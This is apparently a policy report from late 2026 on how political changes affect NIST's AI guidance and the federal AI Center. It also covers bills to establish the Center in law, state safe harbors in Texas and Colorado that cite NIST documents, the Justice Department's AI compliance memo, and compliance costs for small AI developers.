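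So far, the main possible evidence for the critics' theory is that the Center's recent evaluations include no findings on Chinese propaganda. This fits the theory badly, because leaving out such findings doesn't help American technology companies. The reported pause in publishing fits better, although the Center continued to release reports on Chinese models afterward.

Signs of greater influence would include a budget request well above $10 million, a permanent director who stays a year, and a named role for the Center in the classified benchmark. None of these had appeared by early December, but the plan to move the officials was less than two months old.

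The Center could also receive more money while publishing less. This would suit the leading laboratories, which have private agreements with it, much better than it would suit smaller developers.

The Center's uplift draft, which is still open for comment, is an early test. Anyone can save a copy now and compare it with the final version. If the final version drops a warning or a method and the Center gives no technical reason, the critics will have a much stronger case. If no final version appears, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the cause was interference or a shortage of staff.

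## Why is some guidance harder to undo than other guidance?

Very little in federal law stops an agency from rewriting its own voluntary guidance. A statute can require the agency to maintain a document and cover certain topics, as Congress did for the AI RMF, but whoever runs NIST still decides most of the wording. The NIST documents that have best survived changes of president mostly cover subjects that politicians rarely argue about. The Center has no statute of its own. Congress is considering several bills that would give it one, but they would do much more to protect the Center's existence than its findings.

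### How reversal works

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, without public comment, a vote in Congress or an explanation. A single line revoked Executive Order 14110. But an executive order can't repeal a statute or a regulation that an agency has finalized. If the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule for large models before January 2025, it would normally have had to issue a second rule to repeal the first.

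The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes regulations slower to change. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to the important ones and give reasons for the final version, and it has to repeat these steps to repeal the rule. The act doesn't require these steps for general statements of policy or for interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law. NIST's frameworks are even further from binding law, since NIST doesn't enforce them. When NIST asks for comments on a draft, it is mostly following its own custom.

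In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency can change an interpretive rule without notice and comment, because it can issue one without them. The Labor Department had told lenders in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were generally exempt from overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010 without asking for comments. The decision rejected a lower court's view that an agency needs notice and comment to make a major change to a settled interpretation.

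Presidents can add their own procedures, but these don't necessarily last. In October 2019, President Trump ordered agencies to accept comments for at least 30 days before issuing their most significant guidance. President Biden revoked that order on his first day in office.

### Relying on guidance that later changes

In *Perez*, the Court mentioned two protections for people who had relied on the old interpretation. An agency must justify a change more fully if its earlier policy created "serious reliance interests". Congress can also write a safe harbor into a statute. Under federal wage law, for example, an employer that relied in good faith on certain written Labor Department interpretations can avoid liability even if the department later withdraws them.

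Neither would do much to help the six-person company with the email assistant. If NIST dropped Measure 2.7, the company would struggle to show a court that the change had legal consequences or caused it a concrete injury, because it never had to follow the framework. There also seems to be no federal safe harbor for companies that follow the AI RMF. Courts very rarely hold the government to its earlier advice just because someone relied on it.

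Developers can rely even less on executive orders. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces Executive Order 14179, which includes a standard clause stating that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. If officials ignore the order, a developer therefore can't sue on the order itself.

### What the 2020 Act requires

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gives the AI RMF more protection than this. Its framework mandate, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, lists what the framework has to contain:

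- standards, guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks
- common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability
- case studies of organizations using the framework
- voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices

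The framework must also align with international standards "as appropriate", and it can't require anyone to use a particular product. In the same section, Congress made it part of NIST's mission to support guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

Misinformation, climate change and diversity programs are not on the list, so NIST can make the deletions the White House asked for without breaching the mandate. But if NIST removed every reference to fairness and bias, which are on the list, it would violate the statute, and the White House can't waive that requirement. The seller of hiring software therefore has a better legal basis for expecting some federal guidance on bias than for expecting most of the other passages at risk to survive.

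That basis is still limited. The statute requires definitions of fairness and bias, which NIST could supply in two sentences. The list does not require Measure 2.11 in its present form, or any particular test. Congress also let NIST decide how much detail to give, how much risk is acceptable and how to treat dangerous capabilities, which the list does not include. A ten-page framework with twelve definitions and a few case studies might well comply with the statute.

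Congress did not define "periodically" either. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but it would have trouble deriving a deadline for the next update from that word. NIST has to work with other public and private organizations on the framework, which gives outsiders some argument against a rewrite done entirely in-house. However, the section sets no comment period. Members of Congress could more realistically enforce the mandate than a court could, by holding hearings or using NIST's budget.

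The Center has no comparable mandate. No statute defined its job, so the Commerce Department could rewrite that job with a press statement in 2025. Congress does fund the Center, but the funding must be renewed each year and doesn't set permanent duties.

### How long executive orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), political scientist Sharece Thrower studied how long executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 stayed in force. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The method estimates the risk that an order still in force will be revoked in the next period, and how that risk changes with circumstances.

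Thrower found that executive orders are more vulnerable to revocation when the president in office is ideologically distant from the one who signed them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an order has a 2% risk of revocation each year. It then has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. If a hostile president takes office in one of those years and raises that year's risk to 30%, the chance falls to about 58%.

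Executive Order 14110, which lasted 448 days, fits this pattern. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, Executive Order 14141, fits it less well. Trump left it in place in January 2025, then revoked it in July, 190 days after Biden had signed it, in his own order on data centers. Both presidents wanted more data centers built. Biden kept two AI orders that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020, so a change of party doesn't always end an AI order.

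Research on revocation can't show how long guidance lasts, because officials may ignore an order that hasn't been revoked, and finished guidance can remain after the order that called for it is revoked, as the generative AI profile did.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary method for managing the risk of cyberattacks, is the best example of guidance that began under an executive order and later gained a basis in statute. In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to write it, and NIST published version 1.0 a year later. In December 2014, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure.

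The work therefore no longer depended on Obama's order when Trump first took office in 2017, and Trump didn't try to end it. In May 2017 he ordered federal agencies to use the framework themselves, and NIST published version 1.1 the following April. Version 2.0 came out in February 2024, under Biden, and added a function called Govern, which covers how an organization's leaders oversee cyber risk.

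NIST still builds on that version in Trump's second term. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released in October, explains how to connect technical risks with an organization's wider decisions. It uses all six functions of version 2.0 and particularly emphasizes Govern, the one added under Biden.

### The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

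NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a less well-known document, has had a similar history, though no statute calls for it by name. It classifies the ways an attacker can make a system fail or leak information, such as poisoning the training data or altering an input so that the model misreads it. The taxonomy gives people a shared vocabulary for these attacks.

The public draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) appeared in March 2023, more than seven months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. NIST accepted comments until the end of September, and the first final edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) followed in January 2024.

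The political change evidently didn't stop technical work on the second edition, which NIST approved on March 20, 2025, two months into Trump's second term. Its author list (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) includes one member of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Center's original name, and another from its British counterpart. That same month, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" from its agreement with outside research partners.

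NIST's latest draft, the catalog of attacks it released on November 9, 2026, has five of the 2025 edition's six authors. Its stated purpose has hardly changed either. In 2023 the purpose was to help people manage "the security of AI systems" through a common language, and Hamin (2026) has nearly the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The new edition's focus on agents is a response to the technology, and it is much more useful to the email company than the change of vocabulary.

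Guidance can go out of date even when nobody in politics objects to it. In March 2025, NIST (2025) said it planned to update the taxonomy annually, but almost 20 months passed between the second edition and the next draft. That is slow for a subject where a new attack can make an old defense useless.

### Why these two survived

Three other documents have had more trouble than these two. The comparison uses rough judgments about technical content and political salience, meaning how much politicians argue about a subject.

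| Document | Statute behind it | Technical content | Political salience | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Yes, since 2014 | Moderate | Low | Three versions under three presidents |
| Attack taxonomy | General authority only | High | Low | Two final editions and a new draft |
| AI RMF | Yes, with required contents | Moderate | High in places | Text unchanged, revision under way |
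| AI 800-1 on misuse | General authority only | High | Fairly high | Never finished |
| EEOC documents on hiring software | Statutes on discrimination, but no mandate for the documents | Low | High | Withdrawn |

Guidance can survive without a statute requiring it, as the taxonomy did. An agency can also withdraw guidance that explains a statute while the statute remains in force. The EEOC could withdraw its documents because Congress had banned discrimination but had not required the agency to explain the ban. Guidance is much better protected when Congress requires it, though even then the requirement mainly prevents an agency from dropping the guidance altogether.

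Technical content alone also doesn't explain why some guidance survives. AI 800-1 was about as technical as the taxonomy, but it covered when a developer should delay or withhold a powerful model, which people in AI policy sharply disagree about. The taxonomy mostly doesn't address that question. For example, it can describe an attack on an email assistant without recommending whether anyone should release the assistant.

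Industry demand probably helped both survivors, since companies need common terms and don't want every customer to invent its own security questionnaire. It may also explain why the administration renamed the Center instead of closing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed a 2024 bill to write the Center into law, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, includes a statement in which SIIA urged Congress to "empower NIST" and the Center. But industry support did not prevent either renaming, and companies that want an office to exist may not care what it is called or whether it finishes a particular document.

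Low political salience fits all five cases best, but the explanation is a little circular, because it is easy to call a document politically sensitive after politicians have attacked it. A fairer test is whether someone could have predicted the attack from the document's wording. That seems possible here, since "equity" was already a subject of party politics in 2023, unlike "data poisoning".

Five cases are too few to separate these explanations reliably. Salience can also change. The administration now treats the cyber abilities of advanced models as a national security matter, so a future edition of the taxonomy could attract much more White House attention than the first two did.

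### Bills to put the Center in statute

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to establish the Center in law. That year, the House Science Committee passed the bill that the three AI companies had endorsed, and a Senate committee approved another by voice vote, according to MeriTalk. Neither bill became law.

The bill that has advanced furthest in 2026 is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its June 16 text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the Center's fourth name, although a clerical line at the end of the bill still uses the second.

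The director would have to evaluate frontier systems from the United States and foreign adversaries, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and support the development of standards and guidelines. The threats to address include prompt injection, the attack that worries the email company. The House Science Committee also adopted an amendment on standards for AI agents. Smaller developers could get useful guidance from both, although many of the director's other duties concern only frontier systems.

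H.R. 9363 also shows that a statute can preserve a change as easily as prevent one. The 2024 House bill aimed to secure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The stated purpose of H.R. 9363 omits those words, and "safety" appears nowhere in the June 16 text. The Center would still evaluate cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so much of the substance would remain. But a later director who wanted to work on accidents or on models that deceive their testers would have to rely on the bill's broader language about risk and reliability.

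#### Money and independence

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules.

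The safeguards for the Center's independence are weak. The commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director would get a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the Center more access to decisions but wouldn't stop the people making them from pressuring it.

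Publication is a bigger problem for developers outside the large laboratories. The Center would have to publish its guidelines, but it could publish evaluations only if the director thought it appropriate. The White House's reported order in June to pause public evaluations would probably have been lawful under this bill if the director had agreed to it.

The bill also bars the Center from publishing information a developer shares with it unless the developer consents. This is a reasonable rule for trade secrets, and companies might refuse to cooperate without it. But it would affect American models much more than Chinese open-weight ones, which the Center can download and test without anyone's help. The current imbalance in published evaluations could therefore continue even though the bill requires the Center to evaluate both.

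A rival bill from Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, would better protect the science. The April text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would include safety among the Center's purposes and require its staff to follow federal scientific integrity policies. Employees, outside researchers and members of the public could report violations anonymously. But the duties are weak, because the Center's activities "may include" evaluations and research on best practices, so a director could do rather little and still comply. The bill would authorize only $10 million, for one year.

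| Change | AI Security and Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the Center or moving it out of NIST | Prevented for five years | Prevented for six years, if Congress provides money |
| Changing its legal name | Prevented without a new statute | Prevented without a new statute |
| Replacing its director | Not prevented | Not prevented; NIST's director or a designee would run it |
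| Ending work on guidelines | Mostly prevented | Not clearly prevented |
| Stopping public evaluations | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Altering findings for political reasons | No specific safeguard | Discouraged by integrity rules and anonymous reporting |
| Cutting its budget | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The time limits in the first row come from the bills' sunset clauses. When that time ran out, the Center would lose its statutory basis unless Congress renewed it. Neither bill would protect a particular document, so NIST could still abandon AI 800-1 or rewrite the uplift draft. The bills also wouldn't give the Center power to regulate companies.

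#### The broader proposals

A bipartisan Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would also write the Center into law. Its stated aims include helping "companies of all sizes" succeed. Axios reported in February that, under the bill, the Center would work with industry to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft in June. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Center would also certify independent organizations to audit AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This certifying role might protect the Center better than any clause on independence, because if large companies needed a certified auditor to comply with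 the law, they would object to any plan to close the Center.

But the draft would also block state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). This preemption is one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, so it could keep the provisions on the Center from passing even though they have support from both parties.

#### Progress in Congress

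The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on June 25. The same day, it approved bills that would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models and a voluntary program for tracking AI flaws. Both could help small companies that have no in-house forms or procedures. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, said in a statement that she hoped the House would take up the bills before the end of this Congress.

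As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). There is little time to turn those principles into a bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

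## What happens to laws and contracts that cite guidance when it changes?

Voluntary guidance gains legal force when a binding document cites it. A legislature can protect companies that follow the AI RMF, for example, or a customer can write the framework into a contract. When NIST revises its guidance, the effect on a company depends mostly on a few words in that statute or contract. Texas has a law of this kind in force. Colorado passed one that relied on NIST more heavily, then repealed it before it took effect.

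### Fixed and latest-version references

A *fixed reference* names one edition, such as "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023". If NIST revises the framework, the legal test stays the same until someone amends the law or contract. Federal regulations use fixed references: when an agency makes an outside document part of a regulation, the Federal Register's rules limit the reference to the approved edition. A developer can prepare once, because NIST's revisions can't change its obligations. But the law may keep rewarding practices that NIST has abandoned, or fail to cover attacks that researchers have discovered since.

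A *latest-version reference* points to whatever NIST has published most recently. This is appealing in Texas, where the legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. But it lets NIST, or whoever gives NIST instructions, change the effect of a state law without a vote in that state. Some state courts have held that a legislature can't hand over its power this way. Others have avoided the problem by treating the reference as fixed at the edition that existed when the legislature voted. No court seems to have ruled on this for NIST's AI documents.

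Legislators can also refer to "national standards" or reasonable care instead of naming a document. If NIST then revises its guidance, that changes only the evidence about what a careful company does.

### Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024 to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. The bill refers to "the latest version" of the AI RMF in two places.

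The first concerns deployers, the companies that use such a system. They had to run a risk management program that was reasonable given their size and the guidance in the AI RMF, ISO 42001 or a comparable framework. Because the framework was one consideration among several, a deployer could depart from parts of it and still have a reasonable program.

The second is a safe harbor, a defense that the company has to prove. A developer or deployer had to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with the latest AI RMF and ISO 42001, apparently both, since the bill joined them with "and". Alternatively, the company could follow another recognized framework about as strict as the law itself, or one the attorney general had designated.

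The bill set no such strictness condition for the AI RMF. A broad reading of the White House's instruction would allow NIST to remove the framework's material on bias. If NIST had done so, a company could have defended itself against a discrimination claim partly by following a framework that no longer covered discrimination. The attorney general could have added a better framework to the list but could not have removed NIST's.

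The bill exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and annual impact assessments. It had no matching exemption for small developers, so it would have covered a seller of hiring software no matter how few employees it had.

Colorado first delayed its 2024 AI act from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, so developers have no duties under either law in December 2026. xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement further (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

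Colorado's new AI law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments that companies needed for the old safe harbor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The definitions, developer and deployer duties, and consumer rights in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) don't mention NIST. Developers must give customers a description of intended uses, training data and known limitations, and keep records for three years. Because these duties are written into the statute, NIST can't change them by revising a framework.

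A company that adopted the AI RMF in 2024 to prepare for Colorado's law has kept some good habits, but it lost the legal benefit before NIST had changed any of the framework's text.

### Texas's HB 149

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to anyone who develops an AI system offered in the state, regardless of the developer's size. It prohibits a fairly short list of practices, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each other violation.

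A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing (including red-teaming), by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. NIST's guidance is relevant only to the internal review, for which the company must substantially comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognized framework.

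Following the profile therefore protects a company in far fewer cases than it may seem. A company that finds its violation by red-teaming doesn't need to have followed the profile, and one that first learns of a violation from the attorney general probably can't rely on the profile. But the sentence in the statute is badly constructed, so a court might read it differently.

The legislature did not specify whether the "most recent" version of the profile is the one current on the day of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit. It also set no grace period for adopting a new version if NIST revises the profile, and didn't say whether a public draft counts, though a court would probably count only the final version.

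The profile's title could also cause trouble because the statute quotes it in full. It begins with "Artificial Intelligence", which federal agencies now have to replace with "Super Intelligence". If NIST retitled the profile, a judge would probably treat the new document as the next version of the old one, but the statute has no rule about successors. A company worried about this can follow ISO 42001 as well, since Texas accepts other recognized frameworks and doesn't specify how strict they must be.

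### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more general. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". NIST's work presumably counts as a national standard in this loose sense, but no protection depends on a particular NIST document.

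SB 53 also allows a more careful reference to federal guidance. California's emergency services office may let developers follow a federal guidance document's standards for reporting incidents instead of the state's, but only if the federal standards are about as strict or stricter. It must withdraw that permission if they no longer are. Colorado's 2024 act had no comparable protection in case the AI RMF was weakened.

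New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and neither seems to offer a safe harbor tied to a named NIST document. New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act's duties to publish a framework and report incidents apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same revenue figure for its framework duty. For Illinois, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes audits for large frontier developers only.

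California places lighter duties on developers with less revenue, but only if they use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These laws therefore leave out the six-person company with the email assistant and almost certainly the twelve-person laboratory.

### When NIST drops a risk category

The seller of hiring software uses a language model to read résumés and rank applicants. Suppose it adopted the July 2024 generative AI profile in 2025, partly for protection in Texas, and began comparing the software's results across groups of applicants because the profile lists harmful bias among its 12 risks. In March 2027, NIST publishes a new version without that risk. (NIST has announced no such change.)

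In June 2027, an internal review finds that one of the company's engineers instructed the model, at a customer's request, to rank applicants over 50 lower. This is deliberate age discrimination, which HB 149 prohibits. The company removes the instruction and wants to use the Texas defense.

Under the Texas statute as written, the company has to show substantial compliance with the March 2027 version. It can do so even if it stopped testing for bias, because that version no longer covers those tests. If the statute had named the July 2024 edition, a company that had stopped testing would have to argue that following the guidance on the other 11 risks was substantial compliance. Under a general duty of reasonable care, the company could cite NIST's deletion as a reason for stopping, and its opponent could cite ISO 42001 and years of ordinary practice.

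The same review also finds that the software recommends 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for the same job, though nobody intended the disparity. HB 149 offers the Black applicants little help, because under that law a disparate impact (an unequal result without proof of intent) alone doesn't show intent to discriminate.

Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, by contrast, can make an employer liable for an unequal result that the employer can't justify as necessary for the job. The ratio here is 0.6, well below the 0.8 that American employers have long treated as a warning sign. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. They may also be able to sue the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could proceed against a software vendor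 on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

| Rule | If the company keeps its bias tests | If it stops when NIST drops the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statute that names the July 2024 profile (hypothetical) | Defense intact | Defense in doubt |
| Texas's HB 149, "most recent version" | Defense intact | Defense intact |
| A general duty of reasonable care (hypothetical) | Good evidence of care | Weaker evidence, which NIST's deletion helps a little |
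| Title VII | No safe harbor, but the company can find and fix the gap early | No safe harbor, and the company may first hear of the gap in a lawsuit |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Must tell customers about the gap as a known risk | May not know of a gap to report |

The Texas safe harbor applies only to actions under the Texas law, so even full compliance with the profile would not block a Title VII claim. A company that relied only on the safe harbor could stop its bias tests, keep its defense under Texas law, and miss the 20-point gap that exposes it and its customers to a federal lawsuit. The last row of the table shows a weakness in Colorado's approach, because a duty to disclose known risks gives developers some reason not to look for them.

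A deletion doesn't hurt a careful company under any of these rules, because doing more than a framework recommends is still compliance. But if the March 2027 version added a risk on AI agents that the company had not addressed, the company's Texas defense would become weaker on the day of publication. The word "substantially" allows for some gaps, but a court would have to decide how much. If the law cited a fixed version, the addition would not affect the company's defense.

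### Federal pressure on state laws

In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he criticized Colorado's by name. The order did not mention the state safe harbors that cite NIST. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law. Industry had also complained about the law for two years, so the suit was only part of the reason for its repeal. Still, the federal government helped remove one of the strongest legal incentives to follow a federal framework.

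The Texas reference looks safer. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In his signing message, Abbott instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited enforcement. Texas's share of the broadband program at stake was $3.3 billion, according to GovTech. Congress later dropped the ban.

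The December order again threatened some of the broadband money, but it is not the federal prohibition Abbott described, and Texas has kept its law. If Congress did block HB 149, developers would lose little, because the safe harbor would disappear along with the liability it protects against. They would still have to obey the older discrimination statutes.

### The Justice Department's compliance guidance

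Federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a nine-page memo on how they should judge programs that involve AI. He issued it with the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, created in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes the task force as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

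The Department of Justice's (2026) guidance covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI and sets no minimum size. It creates no new legal duties. Under the guidance, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do and what the system did (Robinson, 2026). They should also look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risk.

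For the company with the email assistant, much of this depends on logs. Suppose a hijacked assistant sends a customer's invoices to a criminal. The founders would not be guilty merely because the attack worked, since unexpected behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. But prosecutors might want to know which message the assistant read, what it did next, and whether anyone had ignored a warning.

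The company may have chosen a model supplier that stores no prompts or outputs (zero data retention). There are good privacy reasons to do this. But Blanche's memo gives it as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine to see whether it was reasonable, so the founders would be wise to keep their own record of the assistant's actions.

The memo also allows prosecutors to credit a sensible risk-based program "even if it fails to prevent misconduct" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), but telling the assistant to "follow the law" would not be enough.

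The memo seems not to cite NIST. Neither the department's announcement nor the accounts by Robinson and Smalley mention the agency, though both reporters describe the memo's use of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document from September 2026. But the memo supplements the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, and the September 2024 edition of that document cites NIST's January 2023 AI RMF as a resource, according to Morrison Foerster. That reference is effectively fixed, so a new AI RMF would not change it until the department updated its own text.

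The connection is weak because the AI RMF is a resource, not a test or a safe harbor. But a company that used the framework to record who was responsible for a risk, what it tested and why it accepted the result would have useful answers to most of the prosecutors' questions.

### Contracts and government purchasing

Companies keep most of their AI contracts private, so it is hard to know how many cite NIST, or whether they cite a fixed version or whichever is current. The wording matters as much as it does in a statute. A small vendor that promises to follow "the NIST AI RMF, as amended" has agreed to future revisions it hasn't seen. If the contract instead names version 1.0, or lists the tests the vendor will run, a revision doesn't change the vendor's obligations until both sides agree.

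The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity contract clause, for example, requires contractors to follow whichever version of NIST SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive information, is in effect when the government asks for bids. In May 2024, NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would have applied to new contracts immediately. The Pentagon told its contracting officers to hold companies to Revision 2 instead. A large buyer can suspend a requirement to follow the latest version, but a six-person vendor would need its customer's permission.

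Contracts also can't shift every legal risk. Colorado's new law will void clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). For example, neither a large employer nor the seller of its hiring software could use such a clause to avoid paying for its own discrimination. As introduced, the bill also provided for dividing fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026). The seller's test records could then help show which company was at fault, whether or not NIST still recommends the tests.

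## What does a change in guidance cost a smaller developer, and what else can it use?

When federal guidance changes, a company that follows it may have to check its records, repeat some tests or explain itself to a customer. For a smaller developer, the changes since January 2025 have probably required days of work rather than months. Doing without guidance that NIST never finished may well have been a greater burden.

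### Why small developers might suffer most

Much of the work of following guidance does not depend on a developer's size. Someone has to notice that NIST has published a draft, read it and decide whether it matters, which takes about as long in a company of 15 people as in a laboratory of 3,000. If it takes 70 hours in each, the small company uses 200 times as many hours per employee.

Large laboratories have their own test methods and direct contact with the Center, so changes in NIST's documents also affect them less. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the Center, according to ABC News.

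Uncertainty can also discourage a company from adopting any method. Suppose preparing for a state safe harbor costs $10,000, and the safe harbor is worth $16,000 if the law survives and nothing if it doesn't. If the law has a 50% chance of surviving, a company that prepares now loses $2,000 on average, while one that waits for the legislature to decide, and prepares only if the law survives, gains $3,000. Companies that waited on Colorado's 2024 AI act turned out to be right to do so.

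### The evidence on firm size

The best data on compliance costs come from Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which estimates the share of wages that firms spend on compliance tasks. In firms with around 500 employees, the share was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. This implies that the share was about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest, which doesn't fit the simple version of the fixed-cost argument, in which the share falls as firms grow.

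The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible explanations for this pattern: fixed costs, rules that vary with firm size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs help explain why the share falls from medium-sized to large firms. Exemptions and lighter enforcement presumably help the smallest firms.

NIST's guidance has no exemption for a small company that wants to follow all of it and no penalty for one that ignores it. The study therefore can't show whether guidance burdens small firms the most, but it is a good reason not to assume that they always bear the largest burden.

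Research on policy uncertainty supports the argument more. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* (Kang, Lee and Ratti, 2013) studied more than 2,700 listed US manufacturers using data from 1985 to 2010. Policy uncertainty, measured partly by counting newspaper articles, reduced investment, especially at firms whose share prices were already volatile. It did not seem to affect the largest fifth of firms. *The asymmetric impact of economic policy uncertainty on firm-level investment*, which uses South African tax records, found that small and medium-sized firms cut investment much more than large ones when uncertainty rose, and that firms short of finance were more sensitive.

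These studies cover taxes, public spending and binding rules, and they look at firms that buy machinery. A set of safety tests costs far less than a production line and is easier to abandon, so a company has less reason to wait before building one. Even a small listed manufacturer is very different from a 15-person AI company.

Policy uncertainty may affect voluntary spending differently. According to *Economic policy uncertainty and firm propensity to invest in corporate social responsibility* (2022), US firms invested more in social responsibility when policy was uncertain, and large firms drove the increase. If safety work followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, uncertainty would widen the gap between large and small developers without making small developers do less.

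Surveys of small firms mostly cover regulation. In a 2025 poll by the trade group ACT, *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings*, 21% of firms said regulation significantly hindered their adoption of AI, 24% reported no effect, and only 11% named uncertainty as a concern. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey reported by CIO Dive, 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of differing state laws, up 14 percentage points from 2024. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) also lists policy and regulatory limits among the barriers that small firms mentioned, but those firms were users of AI, not developers.

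Comments to NIST don't show what the 2025 changes cost smaller developers either. SIIA (2024) wanted AI 800-1, the draft guidelines on misuse, to cover everyone who deploys or uses an open model as well as its first developer. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested guidelines suited to both open and closed models. The AI Alliance, which has small companies among its members, commented on the same draft. All three were responding to the first version, before the 2025 changes.

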